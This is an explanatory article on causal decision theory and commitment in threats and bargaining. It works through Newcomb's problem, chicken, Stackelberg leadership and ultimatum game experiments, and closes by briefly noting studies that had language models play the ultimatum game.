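# Causal Decision Theory and Committed Threats: Why Causal Reasoners Give In, and What It Would Cost

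## What do causal decision theory and commitment mean?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given its current beliefs. An agent that follows CDT is called a causal reasoner. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. It is still the most common view among those who distinguish it from its main rival.

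A causal reasoner's choices are uncontroversial in most everyday decisions, but it does worse against people who have committed themselves in advance. It considers only what its acts can still bring about, so it treats a rival's earlier commitment as fixed and adapts to it, even when the rival made the commitment purely to profit from that adaptation. Explaining exactly why requires a few ideas from decision theory and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

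### Expected utility and the causal rule

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The hard part is choosing the right probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study for an exam because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He mistakenly treats passing as settled, when studying would change his chance of passing.

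Suppose that passing is worth 100 to him, that the effort of studying is worth −10, and that studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so he should study.

A causal reasoner does this sum in a way that separates what it can influence from what it can't. It lists the states the world might be in, where a state covers only matters beyond the reach of its present act, including how the result would depend on that act. Then, for each act A:

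EU(A) = Σᵢ Pr(Sᵢ) × U(A, Sᵢ)

Here Pr(Sᵢ) is the probability of state Sᵢ, U(A, Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. The probabilities stay the same from one act to the next; only the utilities change. (This is David Lewis's version, from 1981. Other causal decision theorists use different formulas, which agree with his in ordinary cases.)

For the student, "I will pass" can't be a state, because studying affects it. The proper states are that he would pass either way (40%), that he would pass only if he studied (40%), and that he would fail either way (20%). The expected utility of studying is 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and that of not studying is 0.4 × 100 = 40, the same as before.

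### Newcomb's problem

In Nozick's puzzle, named after the physicist William Newcomb, three ways of choosing that usually agree don't all lead to the same choice. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. She has now left. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both.

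A causal reasoner takes both boxes. Let q be its probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is, because the choice can't change what is in the box. Since the predictor usually anticipates this reasoning, the causal reasoner usually gets $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT), the main rival, is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An evidential reasoner's probabilities depend on the act being considered, because taking one box is strong evidence that it is full. The expected value of taking one box is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking two is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so an evidential reasoner takes one.

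Functional, logical and updateless decision theory form a third, policy-based family. Such an agent chooses the best general rule of response and follows it even after seeing the particular case. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent should ask which output of its own decision procedure would give the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a working model of that procedure, so the agent takes one box because a procedure that leads to this choice will find the box full.

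Policy-based and evidential reasoners agree there for different reasons, and they disagree in an imaginary medical case. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading of EDT, an evidential reasoner gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A causal reasoner smokes. A functional decision theorist also smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's decisions.

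A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the million dollars before choosing, is more relevant to threats. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a primer by supporters of the policy-based family, covers this case. The evidential reasoner now takes both boxes too, because its choice would tell it nothing new about a box it can see into. Only the policy-based reasoner still leaves the $1,000, reasoning that an agent with a rule of taking both would never have found the box full.

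| Rule | Question the agent asks | Opaque box | Visible million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Which act would cause the best outcome? | Takes both | Takes both |
| EDT | Which act would be the best news? | Takes one | Takes both |
| Policy-based | Which general rule of response would turn out best? | Takes one | Takes one |

A threat that has already reached its target is more like the visible million than the opaque box. An evidential reasoner that is certain of the threat learns nothing more from its own choice, so it acts as a causal reasoner would. The policy-based theories give a different answer, but they are less developed than CDT. Arbital concedes that nobody has a general method for working out what would follow if a given procedure had produced a different output.

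### Best response, equilibrium and backward induction

In game theory, a player's best response is the act that gives them the highest payoff against a given act by the other player. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives an example in which two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is friendly, that player gets 0 and the other gets 40. Each player's best response is therefore to do the same as the other, since friendliness gets 50 rather than 40 against a friendly player, and aggression gets 20 rather than 0 against an aggressive one.

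A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Myerson's game has one equilibrium in which both players are friendly, one in which both are aggressive, and a third in which both choose at random with certain odds. The aggressive equilibrium is bad for both players, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

Some equilibria rest on acts that nobody would carry out when the time came. Suppose a threatener demands a payment P of 10. If the target refuses, the threatener can do damage that costs the target L = 100 and costs the threatener K = 5. The plans "the target pays" and "the threatener does the damage if refused" form a Nash equilibrium, because paying 10 is better for the target than losing 100, and the threatener collects 10 without having to do the damage. But once the target has refused, doing the damage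 would cost the threatener 5 and gain it nothing, so it won't do it.

Backward induction means reasoning from the last choice in a game back to the first. Here the threatener would drop the matter at the last choice, so the target can expect that and refuse. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if every player's plan is a best response at every point where that player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. Only the equilibrium in which the target refuses meets this condition. The threat is not credible, meaning that the other side does not believe the act will happen if its condition is met.

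At each step of backward induction, a player takes all earlier moves as given and picks the highest payoff still available. This is the causal formula with a single state, the moves already made, at probability 1. That is why Arbital traces the standard textbook answers about rational players to CDT. Textbooks rarely call this reasoning causal, and many cover only problems in which CDT and EDT agree, but the prisoner's dilemma gives a reason to accept the label.

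Two psychological twins choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if neither does, each gets $1,000. If only one cooperates, that twin gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does, so causal reasoners defect, as do the players in game theory textbooks. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because cooperating is strong evidence that the other twin will cooperate too.

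### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

If a machine will do the damage automatically unless the money arrives, the threatener no longer has a last choice to make. The target then compares losing 10 with losing 100, and pays. Setting up such a machine is a commitment, a step that binds one's later action so that others can no longer change it by what they do or say.

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates commitment with a house sale in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would go higher, so she doesn't believe him when he insists on $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,500 would now leave him $1,500 worse off than walking away, so he would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no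 sale has to accept his offer. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and the bet stays in force. Schelling points out that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

Commitment therefore works like moving first. A bargainer moves first if the other side learns of their commitment before choosing. If two bargainers commit to incompatible positions by letter and the letters cross in the post, neither has moved first, even if one wrote earlier, and both are stuck with their commitments.

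The house buyer's commitment is unconditional. It fixes what he will do, like that of a driver in a game of chicken who makes himself unable to swerve. The threatener needs a conditional commitment, which, as Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, fixes a reaction to what the other player does. An unconditional commitment to do the damage would earn the threatener nothing, because the target would lose 100 whether or not it paid and so would have no reason to pay.

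A threat is a commitment to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out also costs the threatener. Schelling uses "warning" only for cases in which the speaker would want to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would presumably rather not. In the figures above, the cost K = 5 makes the demand a threat. If the threatener gained 5 from the damage, it would only have to point out that it would benefit from carrying it out.

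The definition doesn't require the target to suffer more than the threatener. Schelling made this point against Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who held that a plausible threat would hurt the victim more than the threatener. If K were 200, the target would still lose 100 by refusing, and would still pay if it believed the threat. The higher cost would only make the threat harder to believe. The commitment doesn't have to be absolute either. A penalty for backing down is enough if it exceeds the cost of carrying out the threat, which is 5 here.

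A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can hold the promiser to it or release them from it. People need promises whenever a bargain leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. Schelling's example is a company's right to be sued, which allows the company to borrow money even though it sounds like a burden. Unlike a promise, a threat never has to be carried out if it works.

Most threats also contain a promise that paying will avert the damage. If the threatener can't convince the target of this, perhaps because they might come back next week for another 10, the threat is weaker than you would expect from the figures alone.

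Schelling notes in a footnote that if the threatener commits itself before it speaks, what it says is in effect a warning. It has already changed its own incentives and is truthfully reporting them. This matters for the causal reasoner because the target then faces a fact, much as it would if someone told it that a bridge was down.

The central claim about causal reasoners and threats is that a commitment already made is a state of the world that no present act can change. It belongs among the Sᵢ in the formula, alongside the contents of Newcomb's box, and its probability is the same whether the target pays or refuses. In Schelling's phrase, borrowed from accident law, the committed party has left the target the "last clear chance" to prevent the harm. If the target is certain of the commitment, paying has a value of −10 and refusing has a value of −100, so a causal reasoner pays. The threatener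 may well have committed itself only because it foresaw this calculation, but that doesn't change the values, because the prediction is also in the past.

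## Why does the first to commit win against a causal reasoner?

A causal reasoner adapts to whatever its rivals have already committed to, so a rival can profit by committing first. The rival does this by giving up options. Schelling built his theory of bargaining on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has no reason to try to frighten it into retreating.

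In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. According to the historian Fontaine, when Schelling turned to bargaining in the mid-1950s, the dominant question in policy discussions was how the United States could demonstrate its commitment to the "free world".

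### Ways of binding oneself

Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. If he is the first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or lose the sale, so she accepts. If she commits first to $19,000, he pays $19,000. The price depends on who commits first, even though the house is worth the same to each of them in both cases. If only some people belong to this culture, and everyone knows who they are, only members can make offers that others treat as final.

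People without such an oath need some other device, and a common one is an agent with fixed instructions. Suppose a company's directors authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000, and they can't meet again for several months. The agent couldn't pay $16,500 even if he wanted to, so a seller who knows this has to settle for $16,000. Union officials do something similar when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation. If the members would throw them out for accepting less than $2, the officials can truthfully tell the management that they can't accept less.

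An agent can also help its employer by having different preferences from the employer's. Schelling gives an example in which an owner and a rival each have two options, and the rival chooses first. Each cell gives the payoffs of the owner, the rival and an agent whom the owner could hire.

| | Rival chooses I | Rival chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Reply B | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

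If the rival chooses I, an owner who replies in person will choose A and get 5 rather than 0. If the rival chooses II, the owner will choose B and get 1 rather than 0. The rival therefore expects 3 from I and 5 from II, so it chooses II and the owner gets 1.

Now suppose the owner irrevocably lets the agent choose the reply, and the agent prefers A in both columns. The rival expects 3 from I and 2 from II, so it chooses I, and the owner gets 5. Even if the owner has to pay the agent's 2, it keeps 3. The agent is useful because it would choose A even if the rival chose II, which would be the wrong choice for the owner, so the rival avoids II.

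### The game of chicken

In chicken, Ada and Ben drive straight at each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Each cell gives Ada's payoff first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ada swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Ada goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ada expects Ben to go straight, she should swerve, because she gets −1 instead of −10. If she expects him to swerve, she should go straight, because she gets +1 instead of 0. The same is true for Ben. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other.

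There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. Let p be the probability that Ben goes straight. Ada's expected utilities are:

- Going straight: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p
- Swerving: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−1) = −p

She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, and 1 − 11p = −p gives p = 0.1. Since the game is symmetrical, each driver goes straight one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred. Each gets −0.1 on average. By the same calculation, a causal reasoner swerves if the other driver is more than 10% likely to go straight.

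Now suppose Ada pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out the window while Ben is watching. Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) credits this trick to Schelling, whose 1956 essay has a simpler version in which a driver speeds up until he can't stop. Ben now assigns probability 1 to Ada going straight. Swerving gives him −1 and going straight gives him −10, so he swerves. Ada gets +1 and Ben gets −1. Without the trick, each could have expected −0.1.

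Ada takes a risk, because she gets −10 if Ben doesn't swerve. If y is the probability that he swerves, throwing away the wheel is worth y − 10(1 − y) = 11y − 10 to her. This beats the −0.1 she could expect otherwise only if y is above 0.9. She can be more than 90% confident that Ben will swerve if he is watching the road and she knows he is a causal reasoner.

### The general result

Economists call this arrangement Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in the 1930s in which one firm sets its output before another. A leader commits to a strategy c. A follower sees it and chooses a best response, r(c). The leader therefore chooses the c that maximises

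U_L(c, r(c))

where U_L is the leader's utility. An ordinary player takes the other side's act as given, but the leader takes only the other side's way of responding as given. In chicken, if the leader commits to swerving, the follower goes straight and the leader gets −1. If it commits to going straight, the follower swerves and the leader gets +1.

The leader can also commit to a random strategy, for instance by letting a device decide with fixed odds whether the car goes straight. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in two-player games with such commitments, the leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The same is true of correlated equilibria, in which the players act on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Part of the reason is that the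 leader can always commit to its strategy from its favourite Nash equilibrium, and the follower's part in that equilibrium is still a best response.

Under this result, a leader may do no better than in its best equilibrium, as in chicken. Ada's +1 is what she would get in the equilibrium where Ben swerves. Her commitment is valuable because it settles which equilibrium they end up in.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) generalises this. It proves that in non-degenerate games (roughly, games without accidental ties), if the leader's best commitment involves no randomness, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. Suppose instead that the leader would prefer a different action once the follower had replied. The leader could then have done better by committing to that action a tiny fraction of the time, too rarely to change the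 reply, so the original commitment wasn't its best.

A follower whose best responses are tied might choose either, and the choice can matter to the leader. Suppose that Ada's device sends her straight exactly 10% of the time. Ben then averages −0.1 whatever he does. If he swerves, Ada averages +0.1, but if he goes straight, she averages 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* calls an analysis optimistic if it assumes that followers break ties in the leader's favour, and pessimistic if it assumes that they break them against the leader. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, consider the optimistic assumption unlikely to hold in real applications.

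The leader can usually avoid a tie by adjusting its commitment slightly. If Ada's device sends her straight 11% of the time, Ben strictly prefers to swerve. Throwing out the wheel is even better for her, and it also avoids a tie, because Ben is 9 points worse off if he doesn't swerve. Ties therefore make little difference in generic games, which have no exact coincidences among the payoffs. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed that the leader's payoff in these games is a single number. In other games it can be anywhere in an interval.

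### What a commitment needs

In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins says that a commitment works only if the other side can observe it and the committed party cannot reverse it. Ada's trick fails if Ben isn't looking or if he knows she has a spare wheel.

A large enough penalty for backing down also works, as it did for the house buyer. Suppose Ada keeps her wheel but signs a contract to pay a fine if she swerves. If Ben goes straight, a crash gives her −10 and swerving gives her −1 minus the fine, so the fine keeps her from swerving only if it is more than 9. With a fine of 5, she would still swerve for a driver who was clearly going straight, and she would end up with −6, which is worse than the −1 she would get without the contract.

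The other side must also learn of the commitment before making its own. Schelling discusses a strike in which Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks. He suggests that the engineer of a train could set the throttle to move slowly forward, climb down where the strikers can see him, and let the train roll on without him. The strikers now have to move. They could prevent this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if they can convince the engineer of it before he leaves the controls. If he learns about the locks afterwards, it doesn't matter that they locked themselves down an hour earlier.

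This suggests being unreachable as a defence. One forum summary of the book, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, retells a story about two people who have to meet in rough country to collect a prize. One announces by radio that he is on a certain hill and that his set can transmit but not receive. The other can't argue with him, so she spends two days climbing over rocks to reach him, and only later learns that he broke the radio on purpose. Schelling also gives everyday examples, such as the child who avoids a parent's warning glance, knowing that the parent would have to punish disobedience once the child had received it.

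In chicken, if Ben couldn't find out what Ada did with her wheel, and Ada knew this, throwing it away wouldn't change what he did. They would be back in the simultaneous game, where he could expect −0.1 instead of −1. Being able to find out therefore leaves Ben worse off. This is unusual, since free information can't lower the expected utility of someone making a decision alone. It hurts Ben here because Ada knows he will have it.

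Cutting off communication works as a defence only if it happens before the rival commits. Schelling points out that being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the sender is already bound to the threat. If Ben shuts his eyes after the other driver has thrown the steering wheel out of the window, he only makes a crash more likely. But a causal reasoner can cut itself off in advance, because doing so causes a rival not to bother committing.

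### When the other side sees imperfectly

News of a commitment often comes from reports that are sometimes wrong, but in chicken a small error rate makes little difference to a driver who already gave the commitment more than a tiny chance. Suppose Ada would certainly swerve if she still had her wheel, and Ben hears from a source that is right 99% of the time that she has removed it. If he gave the removal a 5% chance beforehand, he should now give it about 84%, far above the 10% at which he swerves. He should drive straight despite the report only if his initial probability was below about 1 in 900.

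But Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the leader's move can eliminate the first mover's advantage. The argument applies when the leader would prefer a different move once the follower has replied. For example, suppose a leading firm chooses the size of its factory and a follower then decides whether to expand. The leader's payoff is listed first.

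| | Follower holds back | Follower expands |
|---|---|---|
| Large factory | 5, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Small factory | 6, 2 | 4, 3 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader builds the small factory, because this pays more whatever the follower does. The follower expands, and the leader gets 4. If the follower can see the factory first, the leader does better by building the large one. The follower then holds back, and the leader gets 5.

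Suppose that the follower relies on a report that is wrong 1% of the time, and that everyone expects a large factory. If the follower receives a report of a small one, it will conclude that the report is mistaken and hold back anyway. The leader could therefore build a small factory and collect 6, so nobody should have expected a large one. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises gives the leader 4, the same as if the follower had seen nothing.

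van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out equilibria with random choices. They showed that Bagwell's game always has one that is close to the leader's ideal outcome when the noise is small. In the factory example, the leader builds the large factory 99% of the time. The follower always holds back after a report of a large factory, and after a report of a small one it expands about 51% of the time. The leader gets about 4.98 on average. Because the leader does occasionally build a small factory, the follower can no longer dismiss every report of one as a mistake.

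It is less clear which equilibrium people would reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in how accurate the second player's signal was. Experienced players' behaviour didn't support his result. By contrast, Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, studied many models of learning and evolution, and almost all of them allowed play to settle where the first mover has no advantage.

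The dispute matters less for chicken, because Ada doesn't want to swerve if Ben does. Ada going straight while Ben swerves is therefore still an equilibrium despite the noise. So is Ben going straight while Ada swerves, but he would have to be almost certain beforehand that she would swerve, and dismiss any report that she hadn't.

### The weakness lies in moving second

Moving second isn't always a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the other's hand before choosing always wins. In a talk on leadership in a basic economic model, von Stengel said that, under standard assumptions, the follower does either better than the leader or worse than in the simultaneous game. As a result, the players tend to either both want to move first or both want to move second. In chicken, both want to move first, since the follower gets −1.

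Ben could have been first. If he throws out his wheel while Ada still has hers, she compares −1 with −10 and swerves, and he gets +1. His causal reasoning doesn't get in the way, because throwing out the wheel causes her to swerve. It is in fact how he arrives at the idea. The owner in the agent example is in the same position: it gets 1 by replying to the rival with its own best response, and 5 by handing over the choice beforehand. (If Ada and Ben both throw out their wheels before either notices, they crash.)

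A causal reasoner needs a device to make a commitment hold. Suppose Ben keeps his wheel and merely resolves to go straight. If Ada keeps coming, he will compare the two payoffs again and swerve. Ada can work this out too, so his resolution gives her no reason to swerve. Someone who could be relied on to keep such a resolution would have the advantage that members of the "cross my heart" culture have over outsiders. Ben has to use something that will still hold when he would rather back down, such as a contract, an agent or a missing steering wheel.

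## What does a causal reasoner accept in a take-it-or-leave-it offer?

Sometimes the rules already bind a bargainer, so he doesn't need a device to bind himself. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter puts up $10 for two people who will play once. The proposer names a split in whole dollars. If the responder accepts it, each gets the share named. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Both know the rules, and nobody can haggle.

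### One offer, worked backwards

Suppose the proposer has offered $1. The responder can't change the offer. Accepting causes her to have $1 and refusing causes her to have nothing, so a causal responder who cares only about money accepts. She accepts any larger offer for the same reason.

A proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9, since a larger offer would leave him with less. Offering nothing would leave him all $10 if she accepted, but she would gain nothing by accepting and might refuse. He should offer nothing only if he is more than 90% sure she would accept.

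Evidential reasoners end up with the same split, as Yudkowsky explains in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), because the responder chooses after seeing the offer.

Other splits are Nash equilibria too. If the responder plans to refuse anything under $5, the proposer's best response is to offer $5, and the responder's plan is a best response to that offer. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, note that every possible division of the money is a Nash equilibrium outcome. But the plan requires the responder to turn down an offer of $4. Like the threat made without a machine to carry it out, this is a bluff, and a proposer who knows that the responder is a causal reasoner ignores it.

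### Where the proposer's power comes from

If the responder refuses $1, she loses $1 and the proposer loses $9. This would make him the more anxious of the two if he could try again, since after one refusal he would rather offer $2 than go home with nothing, and after another he would rather offer $3. But the rules allow only one offer, so he is committed to it without having to arrange the commitment himself.

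Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, studied a version in which the proposer may improve his offer after each refusal. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, he gets the smallest payoff above zero. With $10 in whole dollars, he would raise his offer step by step to $9, since keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing. A responder who foresees this refuses everything below $9, so she gets nearly all the money.

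The chance to make a counter-offer also helps the responder, and it helps her more when more money is left after a refusal. Suppose she refuses, the roles switch and $9 remains. She could then offer $1 and keep $8, so the first proposer must offer her at least $8, or $9 to make accepting strictly better for her. If only $2 remained, she could get no more than $1 by refusing, and the first proposer would have almost as much bargaining power as in the original game.

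The responder can also commit first. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a forum post, describes a responder who agrees to pay a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99 of a $100 pot. In the $10 game, she might sign a contract to pay a friend $100 if she accepts less than $9. Accepting $1 would then leave her $99 worse off than refusing. A causal proposer who learns of the contract before making his offer gives her $9 and keeps $1. The post adds that merely vowing to throw her money away after a low offer wouldn't work, just as Ben's bare resolution to go straight didn't work in chicken. The proposer could have committed first by binding himself never to offer more than $1, so each has a reason to commit before the other does.

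### A car with one seller and one buyer

Yudkowsky translates the game into the sale of a used car that is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have $3,000 of gain to divide. If the buyer has credibly committed to paying no more than $5,300, the seller can gain $300 or nothing. This is equivalent to being offered $1 out of $10, and a causal seller would accept it, just as she would accept $5,001.

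The buyer could commit himself with a bet like the one in Schelling's house sale, agreeing to forfeit $2,700 if he pays more than $5,300. At any higher price he would gain less than $2,700 from the house, so he would do better to walk away. If the seller had made a similar bet first, she could have held him to $7,700.

Being the only buyer also matters. Güth and Kocher report that when two or more proposers compete for one responder in the laboratory, she takes the best offer and ends up with almost the whole pot. A second buyer who also valued the car at $8,000 would push the price up towards that figure, however stubborn the first one was.

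### How people play

Werner Güth and two of his students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, published the first experiment on take-it-or-leave-it offers in 1982. Each pair of participants divided between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, proposers offered 36.7% of the money on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

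Later experiments had similar results. Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Average offers varied a lot between experiments. The mean was 26% among 21 people in Peru dividing $160, and 51% among 11 people in Japan dividing $50.

Larger stakes bring behaviour a little closer to the causal prediction. The largest pot in the data was worth 17.6% of a year's income per person in its country. Going from the smallest pot to this one lowered the share that proposers offered by less than six percentage points. Responders refused less often when the pot was bigger, but the share mattered far more to them than the sum. Raising the pot by 48% had the same effect on refusals as raising the offer by one percentage point. On an average pot of about $37, giving the responder roughly $7 more through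 a bigger pot therefore had the same effect as giving them 37 cents more through a bigger share.

Decision theorists often cite the acceptance rates for each size of offer on Yudkowsky's page, which come from Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*. In their second study, 306 students each responded to 20 offers out of $10, supposedly from 20 different people, and the experimenters paid a few randomly chosen students according to their choices. The last column below multiplies each acceptance rate by what the proposer would keep.

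| Offer | Responders who accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

A causal proposer who faces these students should offer $5, though offering $4 does almost as well. He follows the same rule that led him to offer $1 before, but he has different beliefs about the responder. Fair offers are therefore consistent with causal reasoning. The refusals are harder to reconcile with causal decision theory, at least for responders who want only money.

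These rates can vary. In the first study, Calvillo and Burgeno showed 184 other students from the same pool a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted it, twice the rate in the table. Perhaps an offer of $2 looks worse to someone who has just seen several offers of $5.

Both studies also included puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Students who solved more of them accepted slightly more offers, as you would expect if reaching the causal answer takes some reflection. But the correlation was only 0.14 in the second study, and by Yudkowsky's reading of the graph, even the best scorers accepted a $1 offer only about a quarter of the time.

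People also don't reliably move towards the causal answer with practice. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which people played 100 rounds against changing strangers. Proposers quickly settled on offering an equal share, and responders on demanding one.

Players don't follow backward induction very well in games with counter-offers either. In the first such experiment, where a refusal shrank the pot by 75%, the results fit backward induction after players had a little practice, but the results of most later experiments didn't. When backward induction predicted that one side would get only a tenth of the pot, no pair agreed to that split. Some responders turned down an unfair first offer even though they could no longer earn as much in later rounds. In a study that tracked what players looked up on a screen, many made their first offer without checking how much money later rounds would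 hold, which they needed to know to reason backwards.

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* concludes from such findings that people who refuse low offers are right, because proposers offer them $50 but offer a causal reasoner only a cent. A commenter objects that in a one-off game between strangers who change their names after every round, nobody can know who refuses. Another replies that proposers would offer only a cent if everyone accepted it.

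Proposers offer $4 or $5 because they expect responders in general to refuse smaller offers, so each responder benefits from other people's refusals. But an anonymous responder who turns down $2 gives up $2 without changing the offer she received.

### Why people refuse money

The causal rule doesn't specify what an agent should value. If a responder hates being worse off than the proposer, refusing can have the effects she prefers. Güth and Kocher similarly say that the experiments contradict "material opportunism", the assumption that people always maximise their own payoff, but not rationality in a broader sense.

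One family of explanations builds a dislike of inequality into the utilities. In the best-known model, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a responder who gets y while the proposer gets x, with x larger, has utility

U = y − α(x − y)

where α measures how much she minds being behind. With α = 0.5, an offer of $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to her, so she accepts. An offer of $2 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she refuses. She is still a causal reasoner, and a proposer who knows her α can still offer her the least that she would accept, which is now $3. The model has a further term for people who dislike being ahead, which would explain some otherwise puzzling refusals. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half, although it adds that some may have wanted to avoid the social debt that comes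 with a large gift.

People are far more likely to accept an offer of $2 when the proposer wasn't able to offer more. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* by changing the proposer's alternatives while holding the offer constant. A responder who cared only about the amounts would treat the offer the same way whatever else the proposer could have done.

This supports a second explanation, that responders punish proposers for being greedy. A proposer who had no better option hasn't been greedy, so there is less to punish. But the amounts still matter. In the working-paper version, Falk and colleagues found that models based only on intentions also failed, and that models combining the two motives fitted the data.

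Yudkowsky suggests instead that people behave as if proposers could predict their responses. Refusing $2 makes sense as a rule if proposers foresee the refusal and offer more, but it is pointless against a proposer who can't foresee it. A desire to punish and a rule of refusing low offers would lead to the same behaviour here, so we can't tell from this experiment which one explains it.

A third explanation is that people learn to refuse bad deals in ordinary life, where others remember who gave in, and carry the habit into the laboratory. If so, refusals should come quickly and become less common when people have time to think or gain experience of anonymous play. The evidence on thinking time is mixed. Calvillo and Burgeno cite studies in which people were more willing to accept unfair offers after a ten-minute delay and less willing under time pressure. But they also cite one in which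 disrupting a part of the brain involved in self-control made people accept more unfair offers, which suggests that refusing can take effort. The evidence on experience fits the habit account poorly, since responders didn't learn to settle for less over the 100 rounds with strangers.

In a variant called the Yes-No game, the responder has to accept or refuse before she learns what the offer is. She loses nothing by saying yes, and a proposer who knows this should offer the minimum. Güth and Kocher report that responders in the first such experiment did say yes. Proposers offered less than in the ultimatum game but more than people give when the recipient cannot refuse. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain part of what proposers offer, and fairness another part.

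In a later Yes-No experiment, a few responders refused offers they hadn't seen. Their main reason seems to have been that responders should occasionally punish proposers to stop them from going further. These refusals look like an attempt to protect responders as a group, since they couldn't have been reactions to a particular insult.

### Language models as players

Researchers have also given the game to large language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models (2025)* tells a model that it is the responder in a $100 game and asks for the smallest amount it would accept. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models (2026)* has models play both roles and reply with a single whole number, either an offer or the minimum they would accept.

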